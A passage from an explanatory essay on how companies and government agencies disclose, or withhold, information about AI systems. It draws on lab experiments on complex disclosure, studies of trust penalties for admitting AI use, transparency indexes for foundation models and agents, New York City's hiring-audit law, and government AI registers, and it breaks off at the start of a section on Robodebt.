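| Some errors, balanced across types and groups | Possibly, through lack of effort | Sometimes reasonable | Owner must show that gaming is likelier than correction of mistakes |
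| Some errors, lopsided or uneven between groups | Yes, unless the owner can justify the pattern | Weak | Usually weak, though a better-off group may exploit the details |

An owner can disclose more about a system without publishing everything. It might first publish the data sources and the system's objective, then show redacted code to an independent auditor, and give the full model only to an expert agency or to a court under a protective order. Unions or public-interest groups could also inspect a system for the people they represent. These intermediaries can have their own interests. An auditor may go easy on the company that pays it, for example, and a government agency is a poor check on another part of the same government. External evaluators also run into secrecy claims when they negotiate with AI companies.

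### What the test would miss

Compiling an error profile requires knowing the right answers. If Amazon had checked its CV-screening tool against its past hiring decisions, the tool could have looked accurate because it repeated them. An insurer that checks its AI against its own reviewers has the same problem. Refusals are especially hard to check, since a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing samples more carefully and, where the right answers are unavailable, comparing decisions between groups, though such comparisons won't reveal errors that affect all groups equally.

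Some harmful systems make no errors in this sense. Instacart's price tests showed shoppers different prices for the same groceries, and there was no correct price to compare them with. An insurer may also apply an unreasonable rule without error. Cofone and Strandburg measure errors against the socially ideal decision, which would in principle expose such a rule, but an owner asked for its system's error rate will probably measure it against its own policy.

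A low error rate can be misleading when the thing a system looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 benefit claimants commit fraud, and a screen misclassifies 2% of the honest claimants and 2% of the fraudsters. It catches 98 fraudsters and accuses 198 honest people, so about two thirds of those it accuses are innocent. A regulator looking only at the 2% error rate might put this system in the top row of the table.

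Cofone and Strandburg also underrate the risk in some disclosures. They say that error profiles raise no legitimate concern about gaming, but a detailed profile of a fraud screen could show that it misses most false claims under $200. They also regard data sources as fairly safe to reveal, even for an excellent hiring model that competes with Google's and Meta's. That view is reasonable for a company whose hiring records nobody else can get, but less so for xAI, whose rivals could collect or license many of the same datasets if they knew which ones to look for.

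The test gives owners a new reason to make their error profiles look good. If an owner refuses to test, Cofone and Strandburg would treat the missing profile as a warning sign and might ban the system. An owner that chooses easy cases or lenient reviewers is harder to catch. A regulator could draw its own sample instead. In the insurer example, independent doctors could review 250 random requests from each group. They would find about 200 deserving patients in each, usually enough to tell a 2.5% wrongful refusal rate from a 10% one. The regulator would need access to the files and money for 500 medical reviews.

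## Experiments on disclosure and complexity

A regulator with access to an insurer's files can sample them herself, but most outsiders must rely on what the owner tells them. How well informed they are depends partly on how they react to silence, long documents and the news that AI was involved. Experimenters can measure these reactions closely because they know exactly what the owner is hiding.

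### Silence

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, so sellers disclose everything. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a two-player game. The sender knew a number and could show it to the receiver or withhold it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

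Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. This worked because many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. The receivers' guesses matched the beliefs they reported to the experimenters, so carelessness alone does not explain their mistakes. Senders predicted the receivers' reactions accurately on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more.

When receivers learned the true number after every round, play gradually moved toward full disclosure, as the theory predicts. People affected by AI-run operations rarely get such feedback. A patient whose insurer never discloses its error rate doesn't find out later what the rate was. A regulator who examines many insurers sometimes learns what a silent one was hiding, so she seems more likely to become as suspicious of silence as the theory requires.

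### Long reports

In a companion experiment, *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) removed the option of silence. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 294 people aged 25 or under played 30 rounds, switching roles at random. The sender had to report a secret number from 1 to 10 truthfully but could choose the length of the report. At length 1, the receiver saw the number itself. At length 20, the receiver had 60 seconds to add up twenty positive and negative numbers whose sum was the secret number.

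If receivers had treated every long report as the worst possible news, all senders except those with a 1 would have had a reason to keep their reports short. But more than 72% of senders with a 1 or a 2 chose a length of at least 15, and most chose 20. Most senders with a 9 or a 10 just showed the number. When the number was 1, receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average. By Jin and colleagues' measure, senders with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have if receivers had drawn the right conclusion from long reports, and receivers earned 30% to 33% less.

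Receivers saw the true number after every round. This feedback had largely ended silence in the earlier game, but it did not end complexity in this one. In the last ten rounds, senders with a 5 or less still chose reports of more than ten numbers on average. Over the 30 rounds, receivers' overestimates of the numbers behind long reports did shrink, by about half of the average error.

Receivers knew that long reports tended to hide low numbers. After the game, they estimated that the number hidden in a report of 16 to 20 numbers was 2.5 on average. The true average was 3.6, and their own guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. They were therefore too suspicious of long reports in general but too trusting of the ones they read.

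The 2018 paper attributes this to overconfidence. Of the 160 participants who took a paid test of four such sums, 34% got all four right, but 42% thought they had. About a third of all answers were wrong. Someone who adds up twenty numbers and gets 6 should guess lower, because long reports usually hide low numbers and her sum may well be wrong, but she guesses 6 if she trusts her arithmetic.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Receivers who overrated their arithmetic did not make significantly larger mistakes in the game. The 2022 *Management Science* version of *Complex Disclosure* also acknowledges that receivers may have been naive about why senders chose long reports.

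These results bear on whether complexity makes outsiders suspicious or makes them give up. Receivers became suspicious, but complexity still misled them. However, they had to answer within a minute and could not send the report back.

### Choosing among AI systems of hidden quality

Erlei and colleagues studied how people choose among AI systems when they can't see how good the systems are. Each of 330 people from the online panel Prolific made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a photographed skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for each right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

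Participants saw different amounts of information:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's score on an accuracy test. Every good system scored about 90%, but so did a third of the bad ones. The other bad systems scored about 65%.
- With full disclosure, they saw the quality of each system's training data too, which exposed every bad system. Erlei and colleagues tried this only in the market where nine of the ten systems were bad.

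In the table, the two columns of percentages follow from this design, and the last column gives the measured result.

| Bad systems, and what participants saw | Right answers if they pick any system at random | Right answers if they pick only among those that look good | Measured gain over no disclosure, in right answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10, accuracy scores | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
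| 6 of 10, accuracy scores | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10, accuracy scores | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| 9 of 10, full disclosure | 23% | 90% | 3.0 |

The accuracy scores didn't change how often people used AI, but they led people to choose better systems. With six bad systems and accuracy scores, participants did about as well as with three bad systems and no scores.

When nine of the ten systems were bad and participants saw either accuracy scores or no information, they handed over about a third of their decisions to the AI, although they would have done best to ignore it. With full disclosure, they could pick out the system that was right 90% of the time, but they used it for only 58% of decisions and so got about five fewer answers right out of thirty than they could have. They may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI whatever its score.

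The experiment is good evidence that a short, honest quality score helps buyers, even when it leaves some bad systems undetected. It is weak evidence that buyers can discipline sellers, because there were no real sellers, the price never changed, and the scores were always true. Buyers also never had to choose between a system with a score and one without, so the experiment could not test whether they penalize sellers who withhold scores. The bad systems were also much worse than guessing, which made avoiding them unusually valuable.

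### What owners lose by admitting that they use AI

A more common kind of disclosure tells people only that AI was involved. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that a human had checked the work or that AI had only proofread it. Even frequent users of AI trusted the discloser less.

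Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, but disclosure isn't necessarily the better choice for an owner. Suppose that admitting AI use reduces customers' trust in a firm by 18% and being found out reduces it by 30% (the second figure is invented). Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. An insurer might reasonably put that chance much lower, since most patients have no way to discover what software their insurer uses.

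Schilke and Reimann think people regard work done with AI as less legitimate. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) again found lower trust and gave the same reason. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that Schilke and Reimann's results, and similar results on news, come from American, Dutch and British participants. It also notes that disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects.

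Some field studies have measured how much business a firm would lose, which trust ratings don't show. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt because they thought a machine was less knowledgeable and less caring. The loss was smaller among customers with experience of AI.

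These were highly scripted calls from before modern language models, so the size of the drop is mainly of historical interest. Luo and colleagues attribute it to prejudice against machines that were objectively competent. But they measured competence at selling, which benefits the owner and doesn't show that customers were wrong to hang up. They also found that disclosing the chatbot later in the call reduced the drop. Late disclosure helps the seller, but customers who learn about the chatbot only after the sales pitch have less chance to act on that information.

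A larger experiment found a much smaller penalty for disclosure. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports on calls from a truck-sharing platform's chatbot to 11,000 drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the caller disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. Adding filler words and interjections to make the bot sound more human made drivers at least 5.6% more likely to respond, and this still helped when the bot had disclosed what it was. An owner can therefore obey a disclosure rule and win back some of the lost response by making it easier for people to forget they are talking to a machine.

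### Kickstarter's rule

Since August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter has required creators to say how they use AI in their projects. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, used this change as a natural experiment. They identified AI projects by keywords and compared how these projects' results changed after the rule with how other projects' results changed over the same period. The rule reduced AI projects' funding by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. If both figures apply to the same typical project, the average contribution per backer also fell by about a fifth.

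This is some of the best evidence from decisions involving real money, but Kickstarter did not choose at random which projects had to disclose. If backers were turning against AI projects at the time for other reasons, the estimated effect of the rule would include that change. Keyword searches can also miss projects that used AI before the rule without mentioning it.

Projects that used more AI lost more, while those that explained their use in detail, or whose explanations seemed authentic, lost less. A very cheerful tone increased the losses. In four follow-up experiments on Prolific, Wang and Liang edited real Kickstarter disclosures so that participants saw a version that was high or low in one of these qualities. Detailed explanations made people more willing to pledge, partly because they raised less suspicion that the creator was making deceptive claims about AI. Cheerful explanations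 raised more suspicion.

A vague admission of AI use may therefore be the worst thing an owner can publish, though exposure by somebody else may be worse. An owner forced by a rule to admit using AI thus has reason to explain more. The milder wordings that Schilke and Reimann tested didn't remove the penalty, but they only made AI's role seem smaller, whereas Wang and Liang's fuller disclosures told people more about what the creator had done.

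### Why the penalty varies

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made news headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whoever had written them. A label that lowers trust in true and false headlines equally does not help readers tell them apart. The experimenters thought that readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. Another study found that listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust.

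The penalty also depends on what people think AI is good for. The trade publication MediaCat UK reported an analysis of eight studies, including data from Meta, in which disclosing AI use lowered advertisements' click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was larger for handmade products and smaller when the advertisement stressed machine efficiency.

Some audiences reward disclosure. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher on trust and quality when the summaries disclosed a language model's involvement. Many of the experts believed authors should disclose AI use. When they didn't know who had written a summary, they looked for telltale words such as "delve" instead of judging the science.

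These experts behaved more like Grossman's buyers, because silence made them suspicious. The penalty for admitting AI use is large only if the audience assumes that a silent firm doesn't use it. As more people come to expect AI everywhere, silence should protect owners less. Owners would then have one less reason to avoid openness, although an audience that already assumes AI use would learn little from an admission alone.

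In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs at a firm to interviews with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters judged all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that AI interviews also raised job starts by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, and that professional recruiters had not expected any of these gains.

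eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI, possibly because it was more convenient. About 7% of AI interviews had technical problems, and applicants found the AI less natural. The experiment compared AI interviewers with human ones and did not test the effect of telling applicants about the AI. But applicants who had a choice knew that one option was an AI, so aversion to AI is far from universal.

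*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 measured effects from 76,142 people, but the aversion varied strongly with context. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of people dealing with the non-AI option rate it above the average rating for the AI option. An owner deciding whether to disclose probably learns more from the results for its own kind of work than from that average.

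AI systems may also react to disclosures. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. None marked a paper down for disclosing AI assistance, but all did when the paper disclosed that AI had done all the work. An insurer that discloses a fully automated process could face a similar penalty if a regulator uses AI to sort the filings.

The invented insurer example set b, the benefit from customers' trust, at 2. These experiments suggest that b is often negative when a company discloses only that it uses AI. If b were −2, the insurer's private return to publishing would fall from −5 to −9, and the social return from +6 to +2. Publishing would still be worthwhile for society, but the penalty needed to make the insurer publish would be almost twice as large.

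### Warnings that people ignore

In other experiments, disclosure cost the owner little because people took almost no notice of it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which a chatbot steered people toward particular products. Some participants saw labels explaining that the AI was promoting products. After everyone had finished shopping, the researchers told them that the experiment was about manipulation by AI. Sales then fell by 5 percentage points among those who had seen the labels, almost exactly the same drop as among those who had not. People apparently learned much less from the labels than from the full explanation.

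In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. It worked just as well when participants were told that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had a significantly smaller effect.

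This result is awkward for disclosure laws. People change their behaviour considerably when they learn that AI was involved, although this reveals little about quality. They barely changed it when they learned that an adviser had a stake in the outcome, which ought to matter to them. A law requiring advisers' stakes to be disclosed would cost owners little, but if nobody acts on the notice, outsiders gain almost nothing. Lawmakers could test a notice on a few hundred people before requiring it.

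### Regulators, journalists and repeat customers

Random assignment can separate how a statement changes a person's reaction from the kind of firm that chooses to make it, which market data rarely allow. But most of these experiments lasted minutes, and their participants had much less at stake than a patient who needs an operation.

Jin and colleagues paired players anonymously and changed the pairs each round to limit the effects of reputation. A real insurer deals with the same members for years and could lose them after a scandal. That threat might make insurers more open than the senders in the game, if members can find out what happened and switch insurers. No experiment here followed the same customers and firm long enough to show this.

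It is also unclear whether the penalty for using AI fades with experience. Luo and colleagues found that customers with prior AI experience reacted less badly, but Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even among frequent users. Both studies compared different people at a single point in time, and people who choose to use AI a lot may have liked it from the start. To separate the effect of experience from that of initial attitudes, a study would have to follow the same people over time.

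Regulators also differ from the participants in having training, more than 60 seconds and often the power to demand a clearer answer. These advantages should protect them from the crudest kind of complexity but may not protect them from overconfidence, since an examiner who reads technical filings for a living could also trust her reading of a bad one too much. None of these experiments tested such professionals.

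Receivers in Jin and colleagues' game had to guess, so the game measures how far complexity misleads people who keep reading. It does not cover people who would have stopped reading if they could, as a journalist can.

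## Counts of what companies and agencies publish

Journalists can't read a report, clear or confusing, until somebody publishes it. Researchers have counted what AI companies publish voluntarily, what companies and agencies hand over on request, and what employers and governments publish because the law requires it. Unlike the laboratory games, these counts record decisions with real stakes. But they don't show who read the documents, and the researchers often don't know how many documents there should have been.

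### What AI developers volunteer

The longest-running count covers the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other firms build their products. An insurer's claims system may well run on one, and if the developer keeps something about the model secret, the insurer probably can't explain it to a patient.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover, for example, how much computing power the final training run used, whether the developer tested the model's risks before release, and which large customers use it. Two researchers score every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Developers can then correct or add to their answers, which raised the 2025 average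 by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public sources only | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports written by the companies | Same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six compiled by the researchers | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged | 41 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from researchers asking companies for information. In response, companies reported information they had never published before, on about 17 indicators each. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The Stanford institute announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but the researchers had also changed the list of companies and the questions, often making the questions stricter.

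The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions lost only five or six points on average, so most of the 17-point drop comes from the change in which companies were included. The four newcomers averaged about 22. Of the nine, Meta and Mistral lost a combined 66 points, while the other seven together gained a little despite the stricter questions.

Some developers did disclose less on particular points. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. These cases are better evidence of a decline in disclosure than the averages are, though they don't show how large the decline was.

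The 2025 scores run from 95 for IBM, the highest in any edition, to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The developers publish selectively, much like Milgrom's salesman, who reports his best results. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four reported risk tests when they released the model. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which would show whether the model had already seen the answers. Wan and colleagues suggest that good test results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the developer.

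Companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data and 26% for computing resources. They scored much higher on their rules for users, which help protect the companies in a dispute.

Some developers gave reasons for their silence. Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. IBM published its computing figures and put the cost of building its model at about $10 million. IBM's disclosure doesn't refute Google's argument, because IBM's model is small and cheap, and a company has less to lose by describing a cheap model than a leading one. The pattern fits threshold models of disclosure, in which the companies with the most to lose stay silent.

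### The middle of the table, and the top

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body for AI safety called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. This is a plausible guess. DeepSeek, which is not a member, scored 32, so membership itself probably doesn't explain the middling scores. If customers treated every missing answer as bad news, as buyers do in Grossman's model, a company in the middle would keep losing business until it answered the remaining questions. These companies seem to face no such pressure.

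Companies that sell mainly to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) scored an average of 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Wan and colleagues think this is because a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on the model's risks and therefore asks more questions.

All four business-facing companies wrote their own reports, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. But report-writing doesn't explain the business-facing companies' higher scores, because among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the four business-facing ones averaged 68 and the other three averaged 36. Four companies is a very small sample, though, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Another company refused to take part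 because it thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a firm that sells to businesses, and including it might have lowered the business-facing average.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders learn what they need. Every indicator counts equally, so a point for the water used in training is worth as much as a point for testing risks. A developer can also earn a point for information it lacks by saying so and naming the company that has it. For example, it can name the cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used, which tells outsiders whom to ask but not the amount.

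The index has influenced policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" and recommends public disclosure backed by independent checks. Rishi Bommasani also leads the index, so the report's finding of opacity is not independent confirmation.

### What AI agents' makers publish

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as updating customer records or booking travel, so it is closer to an AI-run operation than a model that only answers questions. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 45 points about each of 30 widely used agents.

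Eight of the 45 points concerned safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found nothing for 135 of them. The makers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about testing by anyone else. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. This matters because an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools and permissions its maker adds, so a model that behaves well in conversation could still delete the wrong records as part of an agent.

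Agents for businesses did worst here, with information missing for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. This seems to contradict the transparency index, where business-facing companies came out on top, but the two studies looked at different companies, and a public count can't include what a seller tells its customers in private. Staufer and colleagues also found that sellers of business agents tend to rely on security certificates and leave many safeguards to the customer. HubSpot, for example, said an outside firm had tested the security of its agents, but published neither the methods nor the results.

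If an insurer builds a claims agent on such a platform, the platform's maker can't see everything the insurer does with it, and the insurer can't inspect the model inside. So neither company could explain the whole operation, even if it wanted to. The two indexes also cover only the makers and don't count what insurers, banks or employers publish about the operations they run with these products.

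### Asking for information

Requests can bring out unpublished information if the recipient answers, but developers have become less willing to answer. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One that declined said its staff were too busy. Staufer and colleagues gave the makers of 30 agents four weeks to correct what the researchers had written about the agents. Only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the agents.

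These researchers come from well-known universities and publish rankings that companies want to do well in, so a patient or a local reporter who sent the same questions would probably get fewer answers.

Unlike companies, government agencies are obliged by public-records laws to respond to requests for information. The best-known test of these laws for algorithms was published in 2018 by the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* reports on 42 requests they sent to public bodies in 23 states about six programs that make predictions for government, in areas such as policing and criminal justice. They wanted enough information to judge what policy choices each program contained and whether it was fair and useful, but in almost every case they did not get it.

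Brauneis and Goodman considered agencies' lack of useful records a bigger problem than companies' trade-secret claims. Often the agency had never written down what the program was for or checked how well it worked, or the contractor had never told it how the program was built. In those cases, a stronger right to see records would not have helped unless the agency had first created the records or demanded them from the contractor.

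Sometimes the information is public but scattered. For the six developers that did not write reports, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and also had an AI agent search. For each company, on average, the agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on 8. It did best on facts spread over many web pages. Experts still had to check its findings, because some only looked relevant. Such searches make published information easier to find, which may weaken the protection owners get from burying facts, but they can't find what nobody has written down.

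### A legal duty that employers can define for themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires disclosure from employers that use automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's consumer and worker protection department, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor checks it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

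The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the *impact ratio* for women is 40/50 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law depends largely on applicants reading the results and avoiding employers with bad ones.

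For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports, from about 5% of the employers, and 13 notices. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these counts, because the law covers only some tools and each employer decides whether its own tool is covered. The rate would be 90% if 20 of these employers used a covered tool, and 9% if 200 did. The investigators called this condition *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

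An employer can influence whether the city's rules apply to its hiring tool, because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies buy the same software, the one that says the score is its most important factor must publish an audit, while the one that says the score is one of several equal factors can publish nothing, even though an applicant to both would see no difference.

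A suspicious applicant in New York might avoid every employer that hasn't published an audit, but most of those employers may not use AI in hiring. Employers that do use it and dislike their audit results can therefore stay silent without standing out. Ronald Dye modelled a similar case in 1985, in which sellers can withhold bad results because buyers don't know which sellers have any to report.

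The penalties probably don't outweigh this advantage. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. An employer that sees a 1% chance of paying that amount has an expected cost of $5,475, which could easily be less than the cost of an audit. Publishing a bad ratio could also invite a discrimination claim worth far more than the fine. The law leaves room for strategic ignorance, because an employer can decide that it isn't covered and never commission the test.

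Enforcement was weak as well. The law relies on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller audited how the city's department handled them from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. When the auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

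The department agreed to most of the recommended changes. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce more aggressively under a new commissioner with more money and staff, although that forecast covers the department's work as a whole. Both accounts come from law firms that advise employers, which gives them some reason to stress the risk.

The department found 1 problem in the same documents where a more careful reader found 17 possible violations. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it learned little from the documents despite being an outsider with legal authority.

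### What the published audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find under the New York law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and employers post the documents in different parts of their websites. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, erasing the old results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

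Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier study found that 96% of the published ratios were above that level. The two results are compatible because an audit reports many ratios, one for each group and combination of groups. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 of them would have a 56% chance of containing at least one. A reader who sees only the 96% figure could easily think that almost no employer had a ratio below 0.8.

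The ratios themselves may be wrong, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left some people out for this reason, and in several it left out far more than it counted. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *n* applicants from a group applied, *k* of them got through, and *x* applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

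k / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (k + x) / (n + x)

Suppose that 60 more people in the earlier example had applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women and none were selected, the women's selection rate would be 40/160, or 25%. If all of them were women and all were selected, it would be 100/160, or 62.5%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.25, although the published audit would show 0.8.

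On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are very unlikely to all belong to a single group. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. These figures show that the published ratios are often not enough to tell whether a tool discriminates, but they don't estimate how many tools do.

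An applicant also can't tell whether an audit describes the employer she is applying to. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers and thought some came from the same underlying analysis. Shared results can hide differences between employers, because each employer sets its own pass mark, and a tool that treats men and women alike at one pass mark may not do so at another.

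An auditor may use test data when there isn't enough real hiring data, and about 16% of the reports did. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats real people. An employer can comply with the publication duty by posting an audit like this, and a count of audits would include it alongside careful ones.

Other gaps make even a good audit hard to use. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify which job the tool was for, so an applicant for an accounting job might be reading about warehouse staff. In 86%, they couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. Some vendors made sweeping claims. One wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants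 in each group.

Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which announced the earlier study, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Part of this problem would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency in a standard format that computers can read, and that the agency publish them all on one page. Researchers could then compare tools quickly. But a better archive would not reveal which employers have decided the law doesn't cover them. To identify them, the city would have to require every large employer to state whether it uses such software, even if it thinks it is exempt.

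### Government registers

Some governments publish lists of their own AI systems. In the United Kingdom, government policy, rather than an act of Parliament, requires central government departments to describe certain algorithmic tools in a public register. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records that January. Nobody outside government could tell what share of the tools in use those records covered.

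US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 presidential order. Their 2024 inventory contained more than 1,700 uses, and agencies classed 227 of these as affecting people's rights or safety. The American and British governments have different rules about what to list, so the far larger American total isn't evidence that American agencies are more open about each system. Both registers have probably grown since these counts.

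In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked an earlier round of the American inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that had compiled one. Agencies have some of the same freedom as employers in New York, because they decide what counts as AI and which uses affect people's rights. If an official classes a benefits-screening tool as routine office software, it stays off the list and readers can't tell it is missing.

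The number of entries in a register can rise because agencies use more AI, because they report tools they already had, or because they split one system into several entries. A growing register therefore doesn't necessarily mean outsiders can see a larger share of what agencies do. A reporter or a claimant's lawyer can still learn from an accurate entry that a system exists and which agency to ask about it, but usually not why the system stopped the claimant's payments.

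## Case records of automated welfare and enforcement systems

In a handful of cases, courts and public inquiries have worked out, often years later, why an automated system stopped people's payments or demanded money back. Much of the software was simple, and some of it only did arithmetic, so the agencies could have explained it. The records are therefore useful for studying why they didn't.

### What an agency gains from opacity

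A government agency has no profits to protect and usually no rival that could copy its methods, but it can still gain from leaving its decisions unexplained, because people appeal less often when they don't know how a decision was reached. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 demands for repayment of $2,000 each, and 4,000 of them are wrong. Suppose also that 5% of those 4,000 people appeal and win if the letters don't explain the calculation, and half do if the letters explain it. Explaining then costs the agency 1,800 extra refunds, or $3.6 million, plus $540,000 in staff time if each appeal takes $300 to handle. The refunds are no loss to society, since they return money to people who didn't owe it, but they reduce the savings the agency can report.

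Silence also protects officials and ministers from blame and saves the cost of writing explanations, which may be part of the savings the software was meant to bring. It can prevent disputes with a vendor that wants its product kept secret. It may also help catch fraud, which is the only one of these gains that the public shares.

Some agencies pass these incentives on to contractors. In June 2025 the US Medicare agency announced WISeR, a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Each company receives a share of the spending its reviews prevent, so it earns more when refusals stand. Refusals are more likely to stand if patients and doctors don't understand them. The agency planned to adjust payments for quality and to have human clinicians make the refusals, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

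### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 to recover benefits that the government thought it had overpaid. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

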